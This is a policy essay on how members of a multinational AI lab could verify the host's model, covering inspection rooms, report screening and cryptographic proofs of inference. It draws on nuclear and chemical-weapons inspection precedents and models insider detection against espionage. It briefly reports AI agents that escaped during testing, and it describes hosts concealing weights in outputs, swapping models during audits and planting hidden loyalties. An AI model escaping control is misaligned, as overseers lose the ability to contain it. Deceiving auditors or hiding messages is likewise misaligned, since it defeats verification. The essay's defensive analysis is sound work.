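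With a stolen signing key, the host could forge a statement that inspectors could not tell from a genuine one. Repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make forgery harder, because the host would have to break all of them. But, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, every enclave would then hold the confidential material, and breaking one would be enough to leak it. It may be better to control the inspection machines physically. Inspectors could pick them at random from a larger delivery, seal them and keep cameras on them between visits.

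### Deciding what may leave the room

At the end of the visit, the inspectors need to take out a report without taking out the model. Limiting the size of the report protects the weights very well. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. At 10 megabytes a day, inspectors would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to take out a full copy.

Even 10 megabytes a day is more than inspectors need, since it can hold well over a million words. A team that took out one 100-kilobyte report per visit would need ten million visits to remove a full copy of the model.

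Small outputs can still contain valuable secrets. A thirty-page description of how the lab trained the model takes up roughly 90 kilobytes, less than 1 percent of the daily allowance. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes, and a thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key to decrypt it. Inspectors can also remember what they saw. The lab should therefore keep the keys and its training records out of the test room unless the inspection is about them.

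A fixed format for the report limits leaks more than a cap on its size does. A table of 200 scores, each a whole percentage from 0 to 100, holds less than 170 bytes of information. A dishonest test program could still hide a key in those scores, which is one reason for the lab to check the program beforehand. But a table of scores has no place for unexpected findings, such as a model arguing for the host's position whenever somebody mentions fishing rights. Inspectors need some free text to describe such behaviour, and somebody has to read that text before it leaves.

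A screener would check the inspectors' report for weights, training methods and dangerous instructions. If the host employed the only screener, the host could also delete an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. Members could detect this only if there were a record of the deletions. The inspectors could keep a sealed, uncut report on site and give members its cryptographic fingerprint, the number of deletions and the reason for each. Members could then detect any later change to the sealed report and ask for a deletion to be reviewed.

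The lab has to guard against hidden messages too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. The paper's defence checks whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer, allowing for the small variations that hardware normally causes. It was tested on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. A screener could use the same method on sample answers quoted in an inspection report, because a person reading them would probably miss a hidden message.

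### Checking what members are served afterwards

The host could still switch to a different model the day after a successful inspection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and replaces it with an unbiased one during an audit. The lab could guard against this by also serving members from enclaves. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each answer comes with a signed statement naming the model and its audit result. Members could detect a swap from a wrong or missing signature, unless the host had broken the enclave.

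Inspectors can use cryptographic proofs to check a service without trusting the chip. The lab first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like the fingerprint. For any chosen answer, it then computes a proof that the committed model gives that answer to the question asked. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to certify a model's test scores while keeping its weights private.

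Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain a common way to check these sums. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the prover has to give a matching answer, and the number of terms left is halved. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A prover who started with a false total would have to be extremely lucky to give consistent answers in every round. In practice, the prover usually derives the random numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages, so it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

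Producing the proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed more than 13 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) put its overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In the same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves entire replies, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) described one that checks only a random sample of the computation.

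| System | Model it was tested on | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass through the model, not a whole reply |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 70 to 95 times ordinary running | Checks one token by default |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times ordinary running | Does not hide the weights |
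| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights, with more limited tests on larger models | 450 seconds for one proof | Tolerates a large share of false computation by default |

Members would no longer have to trust a chip company, but they would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. They would also have to check which version of the model the proof covers. AI chips do rounded arithmetic, and their results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the steps, so FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that this version's first choice of token differed from the original's at about 14 percent of positions on one set of texts, and for FlashProve the figure was 7 to 9 percent. The lab would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, because a proof about that version does not establish what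 the ordinary version produced for a member.

Song's method works with the ordinary version, but it must tolerate some errors. With the default settings, a host could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. If that tolerance were reduced to a tenth, a proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. The method is therefore much better at catching a host that switches to a cheaper model than one that changes a single sentence of trade advice.

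The extra computing is manageable if members check only a few answers. Suppose the host uses the wrong model for 5 percent of a member's questions. Sixty random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case. If each check takes 80 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, sixty would use as much as 4,800 answers, or about half a percent of the total for a member that asks a million questions. But if the host changed only one answer in 10,000, sixty checks would have a 0.6 percent chance of catching it. Members should therefore be able to request a proof for any past answer, including ones that look suspicious or led to an important decision. The host would have to keep the records needed for these proofs, and it would not know in advance which answers a member would challenge.

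The faster checks can leak the weights they are supposed to protect. Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few random paths through the model's calculations, but each check reveals some information about the weights. Their method is also only guaranteed to catch models that behave substantially differently from the right one, so a small amount of secret fine-tuning might go undetected. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a closed model's weights. The agreement would therefore need to limit the number of these checks, as it limits what leaves the inspection room.

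### Reading rooms, warheads and covered centrifuges

Governments and companies have carried out similar inspections for decades. Microsoft started letting governments examine Windows source code in 2003, and Russia and China were among the first to accept. From 2014, it also opened centres in several countries where officials could read the code but not take a copy. They could look for backdoors and report any flaws. But finding nothing did not prove that the Windows on their own computers was built from the code they had read.

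A British centre in Banbury examined source code from the Chinese company Huawei, but in 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre could not trace that code through to the programs running on British networks. A joint lab's inspectors could make this check more easily, because the weights they test are the same numbers that run in the service, so they can compare the fingerprints of the two directly. But the weights themselves are harder to examine, because nobody can read a trillion of them the way an expert reads source code. Access also did not always create trust. China banned Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014, eleven years after it had gained access to Microsoft's code.

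Researchers in nuclear disarmament have tried to show inspectors even less. Inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements, compares them internally with agreed values and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway developed a prototype together. In a practice inspection in 2009, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead.

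The host may suspect that the device secretly records the measurements, while the inspector may suspect that it shows green whatever it measures. The two sides can build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another, never used on a warhead, to take home and dismantle. The members of a joint lab could do the same with the computers in the inspection room.

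In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts at one point of a detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host secretly loads 700 counts at that point beforehand, and loads every other point with the number needed to reach 1,000 there. A real warhead then brings the whole detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves some points too high or too low. The inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on a trusted warhead and which on the one being tested, so a host that loaded false numbers would risk being caught.

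All these designs let inspectors answer only questions that both sides have agreed in advance. This works well for comparing fingerprints but badly for finding a hidden loyalty, because inspectors then have to follow up strange answers with new questions. No arms-control treaty seems to have used such a barrier on real warheads yet. Bucknall and colleagues still think verification research is one of the better subjects for rivals to work on together, although they warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

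In 2004, Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium at a plant in Resende, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. It refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see the machines, which stood behind panels, because it wanted to protect the technology. The agency needed to be sure that Brazil would not divert uranium or enrich it to weapons grade. That November, the two sides reached a compromise that let inspectors examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges while the machines stayed covered.

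This was enough for the inspectors to make the required finding. Uranium enters and leaves the plant through pipes and containers, so they could weigh it, measure how enriched it was and check that no pipe led somewhere it should not. They could not examine the design of the centrifuges directly, so critics still wondered how much the machines could produce and whether Brazil had copied parts of a European design.

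The members of a joint lab could use the same approach for things they can count, such as chip-hours and the data leaving a building, but not for the weights themselves. Diverting uranium from Resende would have left a shortage in the accounts, but a host that secretly copies a model still has the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

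## Deciding who may call an inspection and who may refuse one

Brazil and the IAEA argued for months in 2004 about what inspectors could see at Resende. A joint lab could replace its model in that time, so its agreement should settle such questions beforehand. Besides promising that members "may inspect the model", it needs to specify who may ask for an inspection, how often and on what grounds, who carries it out, what the inspectors may record, who reads their findings, and what happens if the findings are bad. A weak clause on any of these points can make the right to inspect useless. For example, a host that chooses the inspectors can pick lenient ones, so it has little need to refuse an inspection.

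### Nine national teams or one joint team

The most direct arrangement is for each member to send its own inspectors. The United States and Russia did this under New START, their 2011 treaty on nuclear weapons, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

With more than two states, the visits add up quickly. If nine members may each inspect four models twice a year, the lab receives 72 visits a year. If each visit lasts a week, the lab will usually be hosting at least one foreign team, and often two. Nine teams of five would also bring 45 more people close to the weights, although some of RAND's experts wanted labs to limit access to the low tens of people. A joint inspectorate, one team acting for all the members, could inspect each model twice a year with eight visits and five people.

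A national team might also keep its findings secret. If its inspectors discovered a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, they could give it to their country's intelligence service without reporting it. This would be harder for a team whose members answer to different governments.

Separate teams have one advantage, which is that nine might find what one would miss. If each of nine teams had the 22 percent success rate of the hardest audits described earlier, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 89 percent of the time. Teams with similar tools would do worse, because their failures would overlap. But if each team also had a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest host, the host would face at least one false accusation in 37 percent of rounds. A joint inspectorate could get much of the benefit of separate teams by using several methods itself.

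Using one inspection team reduces the number of visits, but members must trust a team they do not control. Its director may want to stay on good terms with the host, and a mistake by the team misleads every member. The team may also neglect a question that matters to one member but does not interest the other eight.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose both kinds of inspection for a deal between the United States and China. A shared technical body would coordinate verification, and the two powers would also check compliance independently. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information. That risk may be acceptable for two rivals that would otherwise sign nothing, but it would be many times greater if nine partners each ran their own inspections.

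A middle course seems better for a joint lab. The joint inspectorate would carry out the inspections, with two observers from member governments on each visit. Eight visits a year would give two observer places to each of the eight members other than the host. Observers would not touch the machines, but they could attach a dissent to the report. Members could also give the inspectorate sealed tests to run, and only the member that submitted a test would receive its scores. A defence ministry could then test for what worries it without telling the host or the other members. The inspectorate would still need to do its own open-ended search for a hidden loyalty.

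### Short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Routine visits give a host time to prepare, so members will also want a way to demand an inspection at short notice. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state may request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory to settle a doubt about compliance. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that this includes sites the inspected state never declared. The requesting state must explain its concern. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team, and the inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice.

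The inspected state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it has 12 hours to do so. Three-quarters of all its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. The council has 41 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

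This rule can fail in a small organisation because stopping a request takes three-quarters of all members, but the host and the requesting member cannot vote. In a lab with nine members, it would take seven votes to stop a request and only seven members could vote, so one ally of the requesting member could save even an abusive request. In EFAI, with seven governments, it would take six votes and only five could vote, so the members could never stop a request. Counting only the eligible voters would fix this, since the threshold would then be six of seven in the larger lab and four of five in EFAI.

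Once inspectors arrive, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through what is called managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists the permitted measures. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, which the inspectors choose at random. Inspectors may document only facts that bear on the stated concern and may not keep any other information. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way, and it may not use national security to conceal a violation.

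Some of these rules would work badly in a data centre. Letting the host log off its computers would hide what the inspectors had come to see. The convention lets inspectors watch the exits and check vehicles, but it exempts departing staff and their private cars, and a drive holding the whole model fits in a pocket. The inspected state also has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let it into the site, or five days including the 12 hours' notice. Chemical weapons work may leave traces in soil and waste water for much longer, but a host can delete a computer log in seconds. A joint lab would need logs continuously copied to a place outside the host's control, and its inspectors would need access within hours.

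Other clauses would transfer well. No national of the requesting or inspected state may join the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer, and if the inspected state refuses the observer, the final report must record the refusal. The report goes to every member state and includes the team's assessment of how well the inspected state cooperated. The council then considers whether the inspected state broke the rules and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it did abuse that right, the requesting state may have to pay some of the cost.

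Apparently no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, though there have been occasions for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation even though the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

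The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but in the cases of Syria and Russia, states had suspicions and still did not request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the requesting state may have to reveal how it learned of the problem. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a guilty state gets a clean report. The OPCW also has less confrontational tools, including routine inspections and fact-finding missions.

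Members of a joint lab may be even more reluctant to accuse a host they work with every day. The agreement could make a request seem less like an accusation by allowing each member one short-notice inspection a year without giving a reason. If the joint inspectorate carried these out, the eight members other than the host would add at most eight visits a year to the eight routine ones. Members would have to give reasons for any further requests, which could be put to a vote.

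### Objecting to an inspector

A host that accepts inspections may still reject particular inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state may object when the inspector is proposed or at any later time, without giving a reason, and the agency then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its governing board. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* similarly give each state 30 days to say whether it accepts each proposed inspector.

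A state may have good reasons to refuse an inspector, for instance if it believes the inspector works for a foreign intelligence service. But Iran has used its right to refuse inspectors in ways that damaged inspections. It barred 38 inspectors in 2007 and two more in 2010. In 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several others, and the IAEA said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agency acknowledged that its safeguards agreement with Iran formally permitted this.

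A state that never objects to proposed inspectors may be content with them, or the agency may have stopped proposing people it expects the state to reject. A member of a joint lab could not tell which unless the inspectorate recorded the candidates it had considered and dropped.

This right could do more harm in a joint lab, because few people can examine a frontier model's internals and losing five of them might cripple the inspectorate. The agreement could limit how many inspectors each member may reject, but the limit has to fit the size of the pool. If there were 30 inspectors and each of nine members could reject three, the members could together remove 27. It would be safer to let only the host reject inspectors without giving a reason, and to require other members to prove a conflict of interest. Members should also have to object before notice of an inspection is given, so that the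 host cannot remove an expert once it knows what that expert is coming to examine.

A host can also keep inspectors out by refusing them visas. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues. A host should therefore have to issue long-term visas in advance to every inspector in the pool.

### The European Union's power to examine models

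Article 92 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to what a joint lab needs, because lawmakers wrote it for AI models. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The power belongs to the Commission rather than to each of the 27 member states, so the EU has in effect chosen a joint inspectorate.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer has not supplied enough information to show that it complies with the Act. The office may also investigate risks serious enough to matter across the EU, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

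The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators can be given access to the model's weights and the machines that host it, and may be able to alter the system's state while they use it. They can get the same access as the developer's own employees, much as Apollo's parity rule would require. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In a joint lab, switching off these logs would keep a member's questions secret, but it would remove the host's main defence against distillation. The inspectorate could instead keep a sealed log, which a referee could open if the host suspected distillation.

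The regulation also has safeguards for developers. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to the developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides. The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file but may not pass the contents on to the developer. A joint lab could use a similar rule to let a member challenge a finding that rests on another member's secrets.

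The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about their escaped AI agents. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

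On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Such proceedings can end in a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but they differ from an Article 92 evaluation, and the Commission does not seem to have announced one so far.

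Four months without an evaluation is little evidence of whether the power works. Under the article, the office is expected to ask for information before it evaluates a developer's compliance, and the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice". The office may also have too few staff, since the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A joint lab would need fewer inspectors because they would have only one developer to examine, but it should hire them before its first training run.

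The two cases also exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach because they happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A joint lab can avoid this dispute by making the right to inspect apply from the start of training. Otherwise a host could avoid inspection by keeping its strongest model permanently "in research".

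### Spying by inspectors and excuses by hosts

In the 1990s, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments. Iraq kept them out of some sites, citing sovereignty and national security, and accused them of spying. Both sides' suspicions were partly right, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were its own employees, and a joint lab should probably pay its inspectors from the common budget for the same reason.

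Members cannot tell from a claim of secrecy alone whether it is honest. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States once rejected a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. Companies do have such secrets, but a state that was hiding something could make the same claim. Members can learn more from conduct they can all observe.

| Suspected abuse | Observable sign | Possible innocent explanation |
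|---|---|---|
| Spying by inspectors | They ask how the lab trained the model when their stated doubt concerns only its test scores | The scores make sense only with the training records |
| Spying by inspectors | They reject a less intrusive check without explaining why it would fail | The check is new and they do not yet trust it |
| Spying by inspectors | One member's requests always come just after the lab improves its methods | New methods may bring new risks |
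| False security claims by the host | It refuses access and offers no alternative | Nobody has developed a safe alternative |
| False security claims by the host | It closes rooms or records that earlier inspectors saw | The lab has moved secret work there |
| False security claims by the host | It withholds from vetted inspectors what its own contractors can read | The contractors have passed stricter checks |

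Since each sign could have an innocent explanation, a single instance should lead to a question rather than a penalty. The inspectorate could give all members a yearly count of requests, refusals and alternatives offered. A pattern over several years would be harder to explain away, though a new lab would not have years of records when its first serious dispute arose.

### A referee who never sees the weights

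The members also need someone to decide individual disputes quickly. They could appoint a panel of legal and technical referees in advance and exclude nationals of the host and the requesting member from each case. Most disputes would be about whether a request is reasonable, which the referees could judge from the request, the reasons for refusal and the record of earlier inspections. They could decide these cases without seeing the model, so the host wouldn't have to trust yet more people with its secrets.

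The inspectors would first have to show which of the host's claims they were checking and why they needed this kind of access. The host would then have to identify the secret at risk and offer another way to check the claim. The referees would choose the least intrusive method that could settle whether the claim was true. If the host offered no method that could do so, and its own staff or contractors already had the access the inspectors wanted, the referees should normally grant the request.

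Suppose a member suspects that the model favours the host on fishing rights, and inspectors ask for all the examples used in fine-tuning. The host refuses because the full set would reveal its training methods. The referees could order a search of the examples inside the inspection room. A vetted expert would check the file against a fingerprint that the lab had given members during training, then read only the examples about fishing. The referees would receive a short written answer without seeing the training data or the weights.

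This would not work for every dispute. A vetted expert might miss bias in examples that never mention fishing, and the referees could not tell whether the search had been too narrow. They could order a broader one if later tests showed the same bias, but each broader search would reveal more about the lab's methods.

Defying a ruling must also carry consequences, because referees cannot force their way into a data centre. The IAEA and the OPCW largely depend on the UN Security Council and individual states to enforce their findings. Wasil describes how, after the OPCW found Syria in violation and suspended its privileges in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. A joint lab would have the same problem if the host or its allies could veto the response to a finding against the host.

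The agreement could therefore set the consequences in advance. If inspectors found a fault in the model, the lab would have to correct it by a deadline and pass another inspection before members relied on that version again. If the host defied a ruling on access, the inspectorate would record a failed inspection, and the other members could suspend their payments without a further vote. They could also open an encrypted backup in another country, if they had one and held enough shares of the key. These consequences would probably deter a host that merely wanted to avoid an embarrassing inspection, but they might not deter one that had already decided to seize the model.

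## Weighing the claim that rival staff check one another

On the schedule described earlier, inspectors would spend about eight weeks a year at the joint lab, while the lab's staff would be there every day. If some of those staff came from states that distrust the host, they might notice a breach between visits, and their governments would want to hear about it. This is the case for mutual verification. But these staff could also steal the model, so drafters have to weigh the extra detection against the added risk of theft.

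### Why staff may notice a breach before inspectors do

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, and people have to schedule the chips, prepare the data, replace failed parts and pay for the electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts the contributors that developers listed publicly: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A host running a secret project on the same chips would have to hide it from many of these people or recruit them.

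Staff also see things that a host can hide before an inspection. An engineer may find 500 chips missing from the schedule, or learn that a colleague raised the limit on outgoing data. Staff from the host's own country might keep quiet out of loyalty, or because the host can end their careers. Staff from another member state have less to fear from the host, and their government stands to lose if the host cheats. Knowing this, the host may decide not to cheat. Scher and colleagues count on such deterrence in their draft agreement between the United States and China, and add that people working on a secret training run may report it because the technology frightens them.

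In a 2024 version of this argument, Belfield says that a national project could hide the start of a frontier training run more easily than a joint one, because a joint project has to tell its members when the run will happen, how long it will last, and which data and how much computing it will use. The joint project could then share some of this information to reassure rivals outside it. This argument relies more on the information that governments must share than on colleagues watching one another. It gives outsiders some reason to think that the project as a whole is not hiding a run, but it gives members less assurance about the host. Belfield adds that the more each participant invests in the joint project, the less likely that participant is to be hiding another project of similar size. That seems right for large training runs, but running a secret copy of a trillion-weight model takes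 only about 32 chips.

Ordinary companies offer some evidence that insiders notice more than auditors do. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audits did, and that 55 percent of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

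The comparison somewhat overstates how well mutual verification would work. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, and the employees who reported them were mostly protecting their employer from a colleague, whereas the lab's staff would be accusing the people who run the building. A typical fraud also lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which would be too late if a stolen model matters mainly for its first six months.

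Verification researchers disagree about how much to rely on staff. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

### The same staff as spies

Belfield writes that including an adversary would bring "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft", and does not conclude that a joint lab should recruit from rival states. Belfield ranks even a project limited to American allies as less secure than a purely national one, though more secure than a private company. Forethought lists having more actors, which "could make infosecurity harder", among the drawbacks of its plan compared with a project run by the United States alone. It doesn't estimate how much harder,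 and the plan still encourages China to join as a non-founding member.

A foreign engineer is a useful witness because the host cannot give them orders and another government can ask what they have seen. The same facts make the engineer useful as a spy. Staff from a close ally are less likely to steal the model, but their government may be less willing to embarrass the host by reporting a breach. Drafters will therefore struggle to find a country that would readily report breaches and whose staff would be unlikely to steal the model.

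Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. Fuchs was perhaps the project's most important spy, and several of the others were Americans. A member's staff can therefore include a spy for a state outside the lab, and a lab that hired only the host's nationals would still face some risk of spying.

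### A simple model of detection and espionage

Suppose the lab employs staff of m nationalities besides the host's. Each group detects and reports a given breach by the host with probability d, whatever the other groups do. By the same reasoning as in the earlier formula for theft, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − (1 − d)^m

Suppose also that each group has a probability s of spying successfully during the useful life of one model, which here means getting the weights or closely guarded methods out of the lab. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

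1 − (1 − s)^m

Nobody has measured d or s for an AI lab. The closest real cases are too few to yield percentages. They include the uranium company URENCO, whose centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan, and the joint Argentine–Brazilian nuclear inspectorate. The figures below use invented values of 30 percent for d and 3 percent for s.

| Foreign nationalities | Chance that someone reports a breach | Chance that someone spies successfully | Added by the last group: detection | Added by the last group: espionage |
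|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 30 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 66% | 9% | 14.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 94% | 22% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |

Each new group of staff detects fewer additional breaches than the one before, because the earlier groups would already have caught most of them, but the espionage risk each one adds hardly falls. MacAskill's plan would bring in eight foreign nationalities if all nine founders sent staff, and by then another group would add almost as much espionage risk as detection.

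The two percentages are not directly comparable, because detection matters only if the host commits a breach. Suppose the chance of a breach is 10 percent. Going from one foreign nationality to three then lowers the chance of a hidden breach from 7 to 3.4 percent and raises the chance of successful spying from 3 to 8.7 percent. Going from three to eight lowers the chance of a hidden breach to 0.6 percent but raises the chance of successful spying to nearly 22 percent. Whether adding nationalities is worthwhile depends on how much worse a hidden breach would be than successful spying.

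| Harm of a hidden breach compared with a theft | Number of foreign nationalities that minimises expected harm |
|---|---|
| Equal | None or one, which come out the same |
| Twice as great | Three |
| Five times as great | Five |
| Ten times as great | Eight |

The members won't agree on which row applies. A host sure of its own honesty will see almost no benefit in foreign witnesses. A member that fears the host will secretly use the model against it may regard a hidden breach as ten times as bad as a theft. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If having three foreign groups present halved the chance that the host would attempt a breach, the chance of a hidden breach would be 1.7 percent rather than 3.4, which strengthens the case for including those groups.

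The formula treats all nationalities alike, but allies and rivals probably differ. Suppose staff from an allied state have a 10 percent chance of reporting a breach and a 1 percent chance of spying successfully, and staff from a rival state have a 50 percent chance of reporting and a 15 percent chance of spying successfully. Three allies and one rival would give a 64 percent chance of detection and an 18 percent risk of espionage. Eight allies and no rivals would give a 57 percent chance of detection and an 8 percent risk of espionage. On these numbers, someone could accept the argument for mutual verification and still agree with Belfield about keeping adversaries out. The result depends on the eight allies acting independently, which close allies may not do.

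### How the witnesses can fail

Some national groups may side with the host. If the United States were the host and the four other English-speaking founders kept its secrets, only four of the eight foreign groups would be independent witnesses. The chance of detection would fall from 94 to 76 percent, but the espionage risk would stay at 22 percent because all eight groups could still spy.

Collusion is easy to underestimate. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

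The host can also keep foreign staff out of sensitive rooms. If it hid half of its breaches there, staff of eight nationalities would detect 47 percent of all breaches and staff of three would detect 33 percent. Stricter security makes excluding them more likely. Belfield notes that many government facilities admit only citizens, and sometimes only people without close friends or family in adversarial states. A lab that adopted such rules to reach a higher security level would lose many of the foreign staff who could report breaches, though it would also exclude some potential spies.

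A secret project may not need many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a violator could use a small, well-vetted and closely watched staff, and that automation could reduce the number needed. AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs, so the long contributor lists of earlier models may overstate how many people would witness a future breach. The paper suggests training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the breach.

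Staff who notice something may not report it. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of insider sabotage of computer systems in which 97 percent of the culprits had worried supervisors or co-workers beforehand, but the organisations ignored the signs. They also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants and voiced militant views to colleagues. The rules required those colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them reported him. Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Some US Army officers feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look discriminatory, and he later shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood. In a joint lab, an engineer who suspected a foreign colleague might also stay silent for fear of looking discriminatory or starting a diplomatic dispute.

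Governments may also order their staff to keep quiet. A member that learns of a breach could offer the host its silence in return for a favour, or hide what it knows to protect its source. If half of all reports never reached the other members, d would fall from 30 to 15 percent, and the chance of detection would be 39 percent with three nationalities and 73 percent with eight. But governments do sometimes share what they know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

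#### When more watchers watch less

Each group of staff may pay less attention because it expects the others to be watching. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* raises this concern about guards at nuclear sites and warns that adding security staff can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. In one of Sagan's calculations, a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective.

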